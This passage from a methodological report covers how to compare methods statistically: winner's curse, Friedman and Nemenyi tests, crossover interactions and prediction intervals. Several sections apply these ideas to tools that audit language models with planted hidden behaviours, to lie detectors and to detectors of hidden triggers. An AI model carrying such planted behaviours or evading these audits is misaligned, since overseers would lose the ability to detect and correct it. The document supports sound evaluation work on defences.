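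To remove the influence of the dataset, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues then analysed only the results on data from Eclipse, a large open-source programming tool. Research group and metrics were still too closely associated to include in the same model, so they fitted a separate model for each. After adjustment for the number of terms, the model with metrics and classifier explained 36% of the variance, and the model with group and classifier explained 19%. They concluded that the apparent influence of the research group has more to do with groups reusing the same datasets and metrics.

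Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017), in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, objected that the Eclipse data contain only 126 of the 600 results and 7 of the 23 groups. They repeated the analysis on the NASA data, which have 351 results from 14 groups, all with the same kind of metric:

| Source | Eclipse only (%) | NASA only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 3.6 | 21.2 |
| Metrics | 17.8 | the same for all |
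| Classifier | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Group × classifier | not given | 7.8 |

The NASA result is the better evidence that groups differ for reasons other than their choice of data. It isn't conclusive, because the NASA data is a family of datasets, and groups may have used different ones or cleaned them differently. Shepperd and colleagues also concede that the order of the factors affects how the shared variance is divided, and that the "research group" factor probably reflects several things, including expertise and preferred ways of analysing data. Better documentation would help if groups clean their data badly, but if they favour their own techniques, they need to analyse results without knowing which technique produced them.

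Mohammadi, Di Nucci and Tamburri (2023) later re-analysed the same data in *Bayesian Meta-Analysis of Software Defect Prediction With Machine Learning* and found that metrics mattered most, followed by the research group. The order of the leading factors depends on the analysis, but the choice of classifier does not come first in any of these analyses.

Analysts can largely separate the effects of methods from those of research groups and datasets by pooling score differences instead of raw scores. Subtracting two methods' scores obtained by the same group on the same dataset removes the general effects of both the group and the dataset. *A Meta-analytical Comparison of Naive Bayes and Random Forest* (2023) combined five studies of the two classifiers for defect prediction and found no significant difference, though five studies could easily miss a real one. Pooled differences remain biased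 if most groups are more skilled with one method than the other.

### 179 classifiers and a disputed winner

A single team can avoid the gaps by running every method on every dataset itself. In *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014) tried 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 datasets, nearly all from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. They proposed no new classifier and so had no obvious favourite, although they had invented at least two of the 179 earlier. Of the 21,659 combinations, 2.1% failed to run.

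They called the random forest, which lets many decision trees vote, "clearly the best family of classifiers". The version with the best average rank had an average accuracy of 82.0%, and another version reached 82.3%. The leading support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, averaged 81.8%.

The random forest that ranked first was the most accurate of the 179 classifiers on only 12 of the 121 datasets. It ranked first because it was rarely far behind, reaching at least 90% of the best accuracy on 84% of the datasets. Against the leading support vector machine, it won on 56 datasets, lost on 55 and tied on 10, and the difference in average accuracy wasn't significant. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues argued that the forest was still preferable because its wins were larger than its losses, with leads totaling 193.8 points and deficits totaling 139.8.

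Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016), in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, checked the published results and found that these two sums belonged to another version of the forest. The correct sums were 220.4 and 219.6, which gives an average lead of 0.007 percentage points. Two of the ten ties were on datasets where the support vector machine had failed to run.

Wainberg and colleagues also found problems in how the experiment produced its scores:

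- On most datasets, half of the examples in the final test had already helped to choose each classifier's settings. This inflates the scores of classifiers with settings to tune, but not of those without any.
- Each average left out the datasets on which that classifier had failed, so the averages covered slightly different cases. On the datasets that all of the top eight had completed, a type of neural network scored 81.84% and the best random forest 81.78%, which is practically a tie.
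- The smallest dataset has ten examples. The four test sets drawn from it used two of them three times each and left out six altogether.

Three of the top five classifiers were random forests, but Wainberg and colleagues point out that all three ran the same underlying program with different settings and wrappers, which further weakens the claim about families. Counting them as three successes resembles counting four models with the same planted behaviour as four independent cases. A family's average also depends on which members the researchers include. The rule-based family, for example, contained a baseline that always predicts the most common class.

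Random forests remain among the best classifiers in the corrected results, level with support vector machines and the neural network. With 121 datasets, a lead of several points would have been clear. Wainberg and colleagues overturned a ranking among near-equal classifiers, and they could do so only because the full table of results was public.

Default settings can matter more than the differences at the top of that table. *On the Use of Default Parameter Settings in the Empirical Evaluation* (2017) compared a random forest with a tuned support vector machine. With ten trees, the default in one widely used software package, the forest won on just 31 problems and was on average over 2% less accurate. With 200 trees, there was no significant difference. Two careful teams could therefore reach different conclusions about random forests because they used different numbers of trees.

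*Is rotation forest the best classifier for problems with continuous features?* (2018) compared classifiers on about 200 problems whose inputs are all real numbers, tuning every classifier by the same procedure. Rotation forest, a relative of the random forest that transforms the inputs before growing each tree, performed best, though it had ranked 15th in Fernández-Delgado and colleagues' table. The 2018 researchers explicitly limit their claim to this type of data, so the disagreement may be an interaction between method and case. But they also had long experience with rotation forests and used different settings and software, and the two published rankings alone aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

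### Psychotherapy and the researcher's favourite treatment

Psychotherapists have argued about a similar tie for decades. In 1975, Lester Luborsky and colleagues reviewed controlled comparisons of different therapies, counted wins, losses and ties, and found that most were ties. They summed up the result with the Dodo's verdict in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, that everybody has won and all must have prizes. This method is known to count some real differences as ties, because small studies often find no significant difference even when there is one.

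Bruce Wampold and colleagues avoided this flaw in 1997 by pooling the sizes of the differences between treatments. They used only studies that compared two or more serious treatments directly, so differences between research teams largely cancelled out. The treatment differences scattered around zero about as widely as chance would produce. Even on assumptions that favoured finding a difference, they put the typical gap between two treatments at no more than about 0.2 standard deviations. At that size, the average patient in the better treatment does better than about 58% of patients in the other.

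Critics such as Paul Crits-Christoph replied that the analysis mixed many disorders and that many of the studies compared closely related treatments. If, for example, one therapy were better for phobias and another for depression, an average over disorders would hide that interaction. Wampold and colleagues could partly answer this, because frequent large reversals would have scattered the results more widely than chance. But a few real differences in particular disorders could still go unnoticed among hundreds of near-ties, and those differences would matter to a therapist who treats only phobias.

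The psychotherapy literature also offers direct evidence on researchers' preferences, which the defect-prediction data lack. Researchers' *allegiance* is their belief in one of the treatments they compare. Reviewers judge it from evidence such as earlier publications or colleagues' ratings. In a 1999 review of 29 comparisons, Luborsky and colleagues found that allegiance explained 69% of the variance in outcomes. In a much broader 2013 overview of 30 meta-analyses, Thomas Munder and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.26 between allegiance and outcomes, equivalent to 7% of the variance. The later figure is probably the better guide, but an effect of that size could still exceed the difference between two good treatments.

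A correlation between allegiance and results doesn't prove bias, since researchers may believe in a treatment because earlier trials showed that it works. Bias also needn't involve dishonesty. A team may train its therapists thoroughly in the favoured treatment but deliver a weak version of the rival, much as machine learning researchers tune a new method and leave the baseline at its default settings.

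### Comparing methods that nobody tried together

Pooling differences requires studies that tried the same two methods. Medical researchers use *network meta-analysis* to compare treatments that no trial has compared directly. Suppose one study finds that method A beats method B by 10 points, with a standard error of 4, and another finds that B beats C by 5 points, with a standard error of 3. The indirect estimate is that A beats C by 15 points. This estimate has a standard error of √(16 + 9), or 5 points, because the variances of the two results add up. With more studies, the analysis combines all the direct and indirect estimates of the difference between two methods and gives the most precise ones the most weight.

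Case difficulty and general differences between teams cancel out at each step, but the interaction between methods and cases does not. The calculation assumes *transitivity*, which means that A's average lead over B would have been the same in the study that compared B with C.

An indirect estimate can be badly wrong when the difference between two methods varies across test cases. In Table 2 at the start of the report, A leads B by 30 points on Cases 1 and 3 but trails B by 10 on Cases 2 and 4. Suppose one team compares A with B on Cases 1 and 3, and another compares B with a third method, C, on Cases 2 and 4 and finds that B leads by 5 points on both. Even if both teams measure these differences without error, the indirect estimate puts A 35 points ahead of C, while on Cases 2 and 4 A would actually trail C by 5.

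Analysts can test the assumption where the network contains a loop, meaning that some study has also compared A with C directly. Such tests are often weak. If A leads C by 3 points in the direct study, with a standard error of 5, that result is 12 points below the indirect estimate of 15. The standard error of this difference is about 7, so chance could explain the gap, and the analyst would have no firm reason to reject either estimate.

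Several teams researching lie detection for language models compare their techniques with simply asking a model whether its statement was true, so that baseline could link their studies in such a network. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues' honesty training beat the baseline by more than Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors did on new kinds of lie, so an indirect comparison would slightly favour honesty training. That comparison would be unreliable, because the two teams used different models and different lies, and the baseline's accuracy depends heavily on which model is asked. The link would be sounder if both studies ran the baseline on the same model with the same prompt.

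## When a method can be called consistently superior

A researcher who calls method A superior to method B may mean any of five things. The table lists each meaning, the evidence it needs, and whether the results in Table 2 support it. In Table 2, at the start of the report, the differences between the methods (A minus B) are 30, −10, 30 and −10 points.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Verdict on Table 2 |
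|---|---|---|
| A has the higher average on the tested cases | Both methods on the same cases, with enough runs to rule out noise | True, by 10 points |
| A has the higher average on cases of this kind | An interval for the average lead that treats the cases as a sample and excludes zero | Undecided (−27 to 47) |
| A wins on every case | A clear lead on each case separately | False |
| A will probably win on a new case | Many independent cases, or a good estimate of how much the lead varies | Undecided (two wins in four) |
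| A has the better worst case | The hardest cases there are, or a deliberate search for them | False, B leads by 20 to 10 |

If one method is better on average and another has the better worst case, two evaluators could agree on every result and still name different winners.

Showing that A wins on every case takes more data than it seems. With 16 runs of each method per case and success rates near 50%, A must lead by about 29 points on every case for each lead to be significant on its own. The claim also depends on which cases the researchers keep. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, for example, reports success on all seven models but excludes the six that had failed the check of their planted behaviour, and auditors will encounter such models too.

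A method that wins on every case tested can still lose on new ones. If A wins on all *k* independent cases, the lower 95% confidence limit for its chance of winning on the next one is 0.05 to the power 1/*k*. That is 81% for 14 cases, and it takes 59 wins in a row to raise the limit to 95%. An evaluator can reach that limit with fewer cases by using the size of the leads, but this requires assuming a distribution for them. If the leads are normally distributed, a 90% chance of winning requires an average lead of about 1.3 times the standard deviation between cases. In the earlier example, the average lead was half a standard deviation, which gave only a 69% chance.

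A random sample of test cases cannot establish a method's worst-case performance, because the lowest observed score tends to fall as researchers add cases. Worst-case performance is often what matters for defences, since the attacker chooses the case.

### Ranking methods over many datasets

Machine learning researchers usually test for differences between several methods by ranking them. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) recommended the Friedman test, which replaces each score by the method's rank on that dataset. His example has four versions of a decision-tree program, with neither, one or both of two settings (*m* and *cf*) tuned, on 14 datasets. Here are three of the datasets, with AUC scores and ranks in brackets:

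| Dataset | Untuned | *m* tuned | *cf* tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.599 (1) | 0.591 (2) | 0.590 (3) | 0.569 (4) |
| Iris | 0.936 (1) | 0.931 (2.5) | 0.916 (4) | 0.931 (2.5) |
| Lymphography | 0.775 (4) | 0.838 (3) | 0.866 (2) | 0.875 (1) |
| Average rank, all 14 | 3.143 | 2.000 | 2.893 | 1.964 |

If the versions were equally good, each average rank would be close to 2.5. For *k* methods on *N* datasets with average ranks *R*, the test measures the departure from this as

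χ² = 12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1)) × (sum of *R*² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4)

The result is 9.28. Demšar converts it to a less conservative statistic, 3.69, which exceeds the critical value of 2.85, so the versions differ. To find out which ones, he compares pairs with the Nemenyi test, which requires a gap of at least 1.25 between average ranks. The largest gap is 1.18, so the data show that some versions differ but not which ones.

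Researchers who only want to know whether new methods beat one baseline can make fewer comparisons, and Demšar points out that this makes real differences easier to detect. Testing each *AuditBench* tool against the default agent takes 12 comparisons, while testing all 13 sets of tools against each other takes 78.

Ranking the methods on each test case makes it possible to compare them across test cases scored in different units. But ranks don't show how far apart the methods score, so a method that wins narrowly on most test cases and fails badly on a few can still rank first overall.

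### A third method can decide between two others

The Nemenyi test uses ranks among all the methods in the experiment, so the verdict on A and B depends on which other methods took part. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, give an example with 20 datasets. A scores 50 on the first ten and 80 on the last ten, and B does the reverse. Compared alone, they tie perfectly, with a *p*-value of 1. Now add methods C, D and E:

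| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets 1 to 10 | 50 | 80 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Datasets 11 to 20 | 80 | 50 | 45 | 85 | 90 |

On test cases where B beats A, the three added methods all rank between them, so B is four ranks ahead. On test cases where A beats B, none of the added methods rank between them, so A is one rank ahead. B's average rank is now better by 1.5, which is more than the 1.4 needed for significance, although A's and B's scores have not changed.

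This can happen in ordinary research. Suppose a team enters a new method along with several weaker versions of it. Where the new method beats its rival, the weaker versions rank between the two and widen the difference in rank, but where the rival wins, they rank below both and leave the difference unchanged. *AuditBench* has plain and scaffolded versions of the same three tools, so this kind of test could be distorted in the same way there.

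Extra methods can also hide a difference. In one simulation, a test of methods A and B alone detected a real difference 94% of the time, but the mean-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time after three much better methods were added. Benavoli and colleagues also compared two versions of the naive Bayes classifier on 54 real datasets. They made ten comparisons, varying which two other classifiers were included, and the difference was significant in seven.

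They recommend tests that use only the two methods being compared, with a correction for the number of pairs. The sign test counts wins. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks the leads by size, so it detects more differences, but it assumes that the leads are spread symmetrically. Demšar applied both to the untuned program and the version with *m* tuned. The tuned version won on ten datasets, lost on two and tied on two, which gives it 11 wins out of 14 when the ties are split evenly. In his table, 11 wins is significant, but an exact calculation gives a *p*-value of 0.057, so 12 is the safer threshold. The difference was clear under the Wilcoxon test, though correcting for all six pairs would make it borderline.

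A significant sign test only establishes that a method's chance of winning isn't 50%. Twelve wins out of 14 is compatible with a chance anywhere from 57% to 98%. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the two strongest white-box tools, activation oracles and prefill steering, each beat the default agent on 8 of 14 behaviours. A fair coin lands heads at least 8 times in 14 flips 40% of the time.

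### Testing whether a lead reverses

Doctors face the same question when one treatment seems better for some patients and worse for others. Gail and Simon (1985) call this a qualitative or crossover interaction and developed a test to distinguish it from chance. For each group of patients, the analyst divides the difference between the treatments by its standard error and squares the result. The analyst then adds up the squares for the groups where one treatment did better and, separately, for the groups where the other did. The smaller sum is the test statistic. It is zero if the same treatment did better in every group, and large only if there is strong evidence in both directions.

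*Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* (Held, 2024) provides software for the test and an example with four groups. The differences are 0.163, −0.114, −0.047 and −0.151, and the two sums are 4.3 and 10.9. The smaller sum gives a *p*-value of about 0.09, so the one positive difference may be due to chance.

The reversal between the default agent and the agent with Petri transcripts is much clearer. The sum, calculated from counts out of 64 runs, is about 27 for Animal Welfare, where the default agent leads, and about 21 for Defer-To-Users, where it trails. The *p*-value is below 0.005 even after allowing for all 14 behaviours, which addresses the objection that Sheshadri and colleagues picked these two as extremes. Evaluators therefore cannot call either method superior on every behaviour in this benchmark.

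A large *p*-value does not establish that a method is consistently superior. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that tests of this kind are biased and not very powerful. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a software manual, describes a one-sided version whose null hypothesis is that every difference is positive. An evaluator with few runs will rarely be able to reject that hypothesis, even if it is false.

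### Why the winner looks better than it is

Each method's average is its true value plus an error, and the method that comes first usually has a favourable error. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose 13 equally good tools are tested on 14 behaviours, and each tool's interaction with the behaviours has a standard deviation of 14 points, as in the earlier calculations. The standard error of each average is about 3.8 points, and the top scorer will on average score about 6 points above its true value.

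Repeating the winner's runs on the same test cases corrects only the part of its overstated lead that comes from noise. The rest comes from cases that happened to suit the winner, and only testing on new cases can correct it.

If no new cases are available, an analyst can pull each method's score towards the average of all the methods. If the methods' true averages and the errors are roughly normal, the best estimate keeps a fraction *G* of each method's distance from that average, where *G* is the generalizability coefficient. With a *G* of 0.64, a method that scored 10 points above the average is probably about 6 points above it in truth. This adjustment usually leaves the order unchanged but gives a better idea of how much a user will gain by switching methods.

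### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

Some researchers doubt that any method can be superior in general, and cite the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert proved one for machine learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved another for search and optimisation in 1997. According to the 1996 theorem, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on unseen examples if every possible problem is weighted equally.

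For example, a lie detector has learned which of three statements are lies and must judge a fourth. Only two ways of labelling all four statements agree with the three known labels, one in which the fourth is a lie and one in which it is not. Averaged over these two, any rule for guessing is right half the time.

This argument depends on weighting all possible worlds equally. Worlds in which lies have nothing in common vastly outnumber those in which lies follow a pattern, so the weighting assumes that experience with past lies is no help in detecting new ones. Real lies do have things in common, which is why detectors in the earlier experiments did much better than chance. A method can do better than others on the problems that occur and worse on patternless ones that nobody will meet. The theorems do mean that a claim of superiority needs a stated range of cases, since no learning method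 can be better over all conceivable ones.

### Choosing a method for each case

An evaluator can look for a rule that picks a method for each case instead of looking for one best method overall. John Rice described this in 1976 as the algorithm selection problem, which involves measuring some features of a case in advance and using them to predict which method will do best on it.

Selecting a method for each case could add at most the average of the best score on each case minus the average score of the best single method. This is 5 points in Table 2 (60 − 55) and zero in Table 1, because A is best on every case.

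Real selection rules make mistakes, and in Table 2 a rule can be right on most cases and still score lower than always using A. A rule that is right with probability *p* on every case scores 40 + 20*p*, so choosing at random scores 50, and a rule has to be right more than 75% of the time to beat always using A. Always using A picks the better method on only half of the cases, but those are the cases where the methods differ by 30 points.

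Noise makes choosing the best method for each case look more valuable than it is, because the winner's curse applies to every case. If 13 tools all had a success rate of 50% on every model, the best observed score per model with 16 runs each would average about 71%. An evaluator could easily mistake the extra 21 points for a benefit of matching tools to models. Choosing on one set of data and scoring the choice on another, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for probes, avoids this bias.

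A more basic obstacle is that the best choice between the default agent and the Petri transcripts may depend on the hidden behaviour, which is what the audit is meant to find. Auditors therefore have to choose based on what they can see beforehand, such as the training method. They also can't learn a rule from past audits of ordinary models, because nobody knows which of those audits missed something.

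### Running several methods together

An auditor who can't choose between methods can run several and pool what they find. This should be compared with spending the same effort on repeated runs of the best method. If runs in Table 2 succeed independently and the auditor recognises a correct finding, one run of A and one of B succeed on 69% of cases on average. Two runs of A succeed on 69.5%, so adding B gains nothing over running A again, despite the reversals.

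The result changes if a method's misses are systematic. If A scores 50% on Case 3 because it always finds the same half of the flaws of that type, a second run would add nothing there, but a different method might. Repetition helped in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, where pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised the success rate on one model from 13% to 42%. If the runs had been independent and right answers always recognized, four agents would have reached 43%, so either the agents tend to miss the same things or a right answer is hard to pick out among wrong ones.

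Computer security researchers have measured how much combining methods can help. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 passwords and keys exposed by web applications. All nine missed the same 27 (13.9%), so no combination of them could find more than about 86%. Combining methods from different sources may reduce these shared misses. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a programme in which several teams built detectors for hidden triggers planted in AI models. Combining detectors from different teams gave better predictions than combining those of one team.

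Pooling detectors also combines their false alarms. In *Beyond F1* (2026), one scanner flagged all 70 families of malicious AI model files, leaving none for two further scanners to catch. But it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless families, and adding scanners can't remove those false alarms when a single flag is enough to label a file malicious. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) paired detectors of malicious software packages and scored them on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. Pairing helped the weakest detector most, by 0.08 on average, and lowered the scores of the two strongest by 0.05 and 0.04. *WAInjectBench* (2025) tested requiring a majority of detectors to agree, which reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

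Running several methods therefore makes most sense when they miss different things and findings take little work to check. *AuditBench* makes pooling look better than it would be in practice because it doesn't penalize wrong guesses. Running separate audits and merging the findings at the end would avoid the kind of distraction that the Petri transcripts caused.

### The best tool in AuditBench

Scaffolded text completion has the highest average on the tested models, 58.0%, about two standard errors of run-to-run noise ahead of the runner-up. Its average lead over the default agent would probably hold for new behaviours planted in the same ways, but its lead over the other two scaffolded tools might not.

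The method does not win on every case. It tied with scaffolded prefilling on one of the Anti-AI Regulation models, and its average lead over the default agent on the 14 hardest models is too small for it to have clearly beaten that agent on every one.

The tool's chance of beating the default agent on a new case depends on how the developer trained the model. If its lead has a standard deviation of 20 points between behaviours, the tool would beat the default agent on about 87% of new behaviours, averaged over the four training recipes. With the hardest recipe alone, the figure is at most 54%. There is also no evidence that the tool has the best worst-case performance, because no tool clearly beats the default agent on the hardest group.

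Newer tools may already have overtaken it on the tested models. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on across several hundred fine-tuned copies of Llama with known behaviours, so that each copy describes its own behaviour when asked. With this add-on, the investigator agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. That 53% is lower than the 58.0% in the corrected *AuditBench* results, probably because it predates the retraining of the faulty models, so the add-on's real lead could be much smaller than 6 points.

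Honesty steering, the worst tool in the original comparison, has improved even more. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) changed how the steering is applied and used new data to find the honesty direction. On models trained on documents, its success rate rose from 35–39% to 83–91%, about level with scaffolded text completion on the same models. The new version has no results on the harder models trained on transcripts. The original ranking was based on one team's version of honesty steering, and a better version came near the top on half of the benchmark.

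## What an evaluation should report

Readers can tell which of the five claims of superiority a comparison supports only if evaluators publish more than each method's average. Most of the extra information already exists when the experiment ends, so reporting it requires little except space.

### The full table, the cases and the tuning

Evaluators should include a table of every method's score on every case, with the number of runs behind each score, and mark which cells failed or are missing. Without this table, readers can't see reversals or calculate the error of any comparison the evaluators did not make themselves.

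An error bar on each method's average can't replace the table, because it doesn't use the pairing of scores by test case. Wang points out that the developers of Llama 3 published separate 95% intervals of about 7 points either side of each score. Two models with such intervals must differ by about 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant, and many of the published comparisons don't. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 12 points if the analyst has only their totals. With paired scores and several answers per problem, a difference of 2 to 4 points is typically enough.

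Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a different reason for making results for individual test items the default. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, they argue that without such results nobody can assess whether a benchmark measures what its designers claim.

Evaluators should report who built the test cases, what recipe they used, and how many of the cases are independent. A reader told only that *AuditBench* has 56 models can't tell that it has just 14 different behaviours. Evaluators should also list the cases they dropped and why, since dropping the cases on which a method failed makes the method look reliable.

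An evaluation should list the cases used for tuning, so that readers don't mistake a good fit to those cases for general quality. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls tuning on the data used for the final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

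Those shares suit a benchmark with thousands of questions, and the guidance calls them a rule of thumb. They would leave only three or four of 14 planted behaviours for the test. If a method's lead varies across behaviours with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval from four behaviours is the average plus or minus 32 points, compared with 12 for all 14. Researchers with so few cases can instead tune on ten behaviours, test on the other four, and repeat with different groups until every behaviour has been used for testing. They then have to tune several times, and they should report how much effort they put into each method.

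### Intervals for the average and for the next case

An interval that covers only variation between runs describes the tested cases, but readers will often mistake it for a statement about new ones. Evaluators should therefore also calculate the interval over cases and say which population it describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

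ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's department for innovation and industry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for similar questions. According to the guide, a rival with 87 correct answers may not be better, because the two intervals overlap. That conclusion is right for these numbers, but overlap is a poor test when both models answered the same questions. Suppose the rival got the same 83 right and six more. Its interval, 81% to 94%, would still overlap with the first, but a sign test on the six questions where the models differ gives a *p*-value of 0.03. An evaluation that compares models on the same questions should therefore report an interval for the difference between their scores.

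Even that interval concerns the average lead, while an auditor usually has one model to examine. A *prediction interval* gives the range in which the lead on one new case should fall:

average lead ± *t* × √(*V* + *S*²)

Here *V* is the variance of the true lead between cases, *S* is the standard error of the average lead, and *t* is the usual multiplier for the number of cases (2.16 for 14). If the runs are noisy, analysts have to subtract the noise before they calculate *V*. For an average lead of 10 points and a standard deviation of 20, with negligible noise, the two intervals are:

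| Cases | 95% interval for the average lead | 95% prediction interval for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −22 to 42 | −61 to 81 |
| 14 | −2 to 22 | −35 to 55 |
| 56 | 5 to 15 | −30 to 50 |
| Unlimited | 10 | −29 to 49 |

More cases make the average more certain, but the prediction interval can't become narrower than the real spread of the leads. A reader who sees only "5 to 15" could easily think the method will help on the next model.

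In 2016, Joanna IntHout and colleagues urged medical researchers to report a prediction interval with every meta-analysis. They examined 479 meta-analyses in which a treatment had a statistically significant average effect and the effect varied between studies. In 72% of them, the prediction interval included the possibility of no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

The formula assumes the leads are normally distributed. If they fall into two clusters, as in Table 2, the leads themselves are more informative than any interval, which is another reason to publish the table.

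### The baseline, the worst case and the prompt

Evaluators should report how many test cases each method wins, loses and ties against a simple baseline, such as asking the model directly. These counts show whether a method's average lead comes entirely from a few large wins, and the baseline keeps a method from looking good only because its rivals are weak. Small leads may be noise, so evaluators have to say in advance how large a lead counts as a win.

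An evaluation should report the worst case because an average can hide a complete failure. However, the lowest of many noisy scores usually understates the method's true success rate on that case. If a method succeeds half the time on each of 14 cases, the lowest rate observed with 16 runs per case will be about 29% on average. Fresh runs on the lowest-scoring case correct this error. A perfect score on a few runs is also weak evidence of safety. A defence that stops 16 attempts out of 16 could still let through as many as 17% of such attempts in the long run.

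Evaluators should publish the exact prompt, answer format and scoring rule, and try at least one alternative. Changing the answer format alone moved Gringras's safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. Less visible settings can matter too. In a 2024 joint exercise, institutes in the international network tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and got different scores. The network later advised evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the sampling settings and the evaluation code version. Providers may run the same model with a shorter context or compressed weights, so two teams can unknowingly test different setups.

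### Claiming that there is no difference

Researchers often write that two methods "did not differ" when they mean that the difference was not statistically significant. A small experiment will usually find no significant difference whether or not the methods differ. For example, the instruction-following check in Chen and colleagues' study could have detected only large losses.

To claim equivalence, evaluators need a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. They then test whether the true difference is above the margin's lower limit and whether it is below its upper limit. Doing each test at the 5% level is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the average difference lies entirely inside the margin. In Table 2 that interval runs from −17 to 37 points, so with a margin of 5 points, evaluators can claim neither a difference nor equivalence.

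Evaluators have to set the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they could choose one to fit almost any result. Gringras registered a margin of 2 points. The right size depends on the use. For example, a developer might accept a loss of 5 points for a defence that costs a tenth as much to run, but not for one that costs the same.

Showing that two methods are equivalent takes more cases than many researchers expect. If the methods have the same true average and one's lead over the other has a standard deviation of 20 points across cases, an experiment needs about 140 cases for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points. That result would apply only to the averages, and a reversal like the one with the Petri transcripts can occur even when the averages are equal.

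### A paragraph instead of a line

Suppose that the researchers behind Table 2 planted all four flaws with one training recipe, did 1,000 runs per cell and registered a 5-point margin. A typical summary of their results would be:

> Method A outperformed Method B, with an average success rate of 55% compared with 45%.

A fuller report would read:

> Method A succeeded in 55% of runs and Method B, our baseline, in 45%, averaged over four cases, each a model with a planted flaw. A led by 30 points on Cases 1 and 3 and trailed by 10 on Cases 2 and 4. The 95% interval for A's average lead on flaws of this kind is −27 to 47 points, and the prediction interval for its lead on one new flaw is −72 to 92. We can't conclude from these data that either method is better, or that the two are equivalent within the 5-point margin we registered in advance. A's lowest score was 10% (Case 4) and B's was 20%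 (Cases 3 and 4). We planted all four flaws with the same recipe, dropped none, and tuned both methods for the same time on two other models. We ran each method 1,000 times on each case. Both methods used the same open-ended prompt, and a second wording gave the same winner on every case. The appendix has all scores and both prompts.

A reader of the second version who expects flaws like the one in Case 2 would choose B. The prediction interval is very wide because it is hard to estimate how much the lead varies from only four cases. The researchers may be embarrassed to report it, but omitting it would not make their experiment more informative.

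### What current guidance covers

NIST published a draft of its own guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The international network's guidance still cited the draft in July. The NIST centre that wrote it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 covers several of the items above. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft also distinguishes variation between a model's answers from variation between test items, and warns that the usual analysis may not account for the prompt's format. It describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice.

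The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that the same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. They recommend reporting the variation between runs for each task, the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. A plain success rate doesn't distinguish an answer in the wrong format from a deleted production database. For safety methods, the severity of a miss matters as much as its frequency, but neither the table of cells nor the lowest score shows severity.

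The International Network recommends standard errors or other measures of uncertainty, several trials per item, and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. But its guidance doesn't cover safeguard testing, evaluations of agents, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results, so it mostly excludes auditing tools and defences. It also doesn't mention prediction intervals or equivalence margins.

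In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for the documents that developers publish with new models. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse and drew on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed and colleagues (2025) used STREAM to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available, so they don't represent how developers generally report their tests.

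All this guidance was written mainly for measuring models. An evaluator could follow it closely and still publish a comparison of safety techniques that hides every reversal in their ranking from one test case to another.

### The cost of trying everything on everything

Crossed designs require many runs. In *AuditBench*, each new tool adds 896. The International Network says it is an open question which practices evaluators with small budgets should prioritize.

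Anthropic recommends calculating beforehand how many cases an evaluation needs (a power analysis), and notes that this may show the evaluation isn't worth running. With a standard deviation of 20 points between cases, an evaluation needs 34 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 10 points, and 128 cases for a lead of 5 points.

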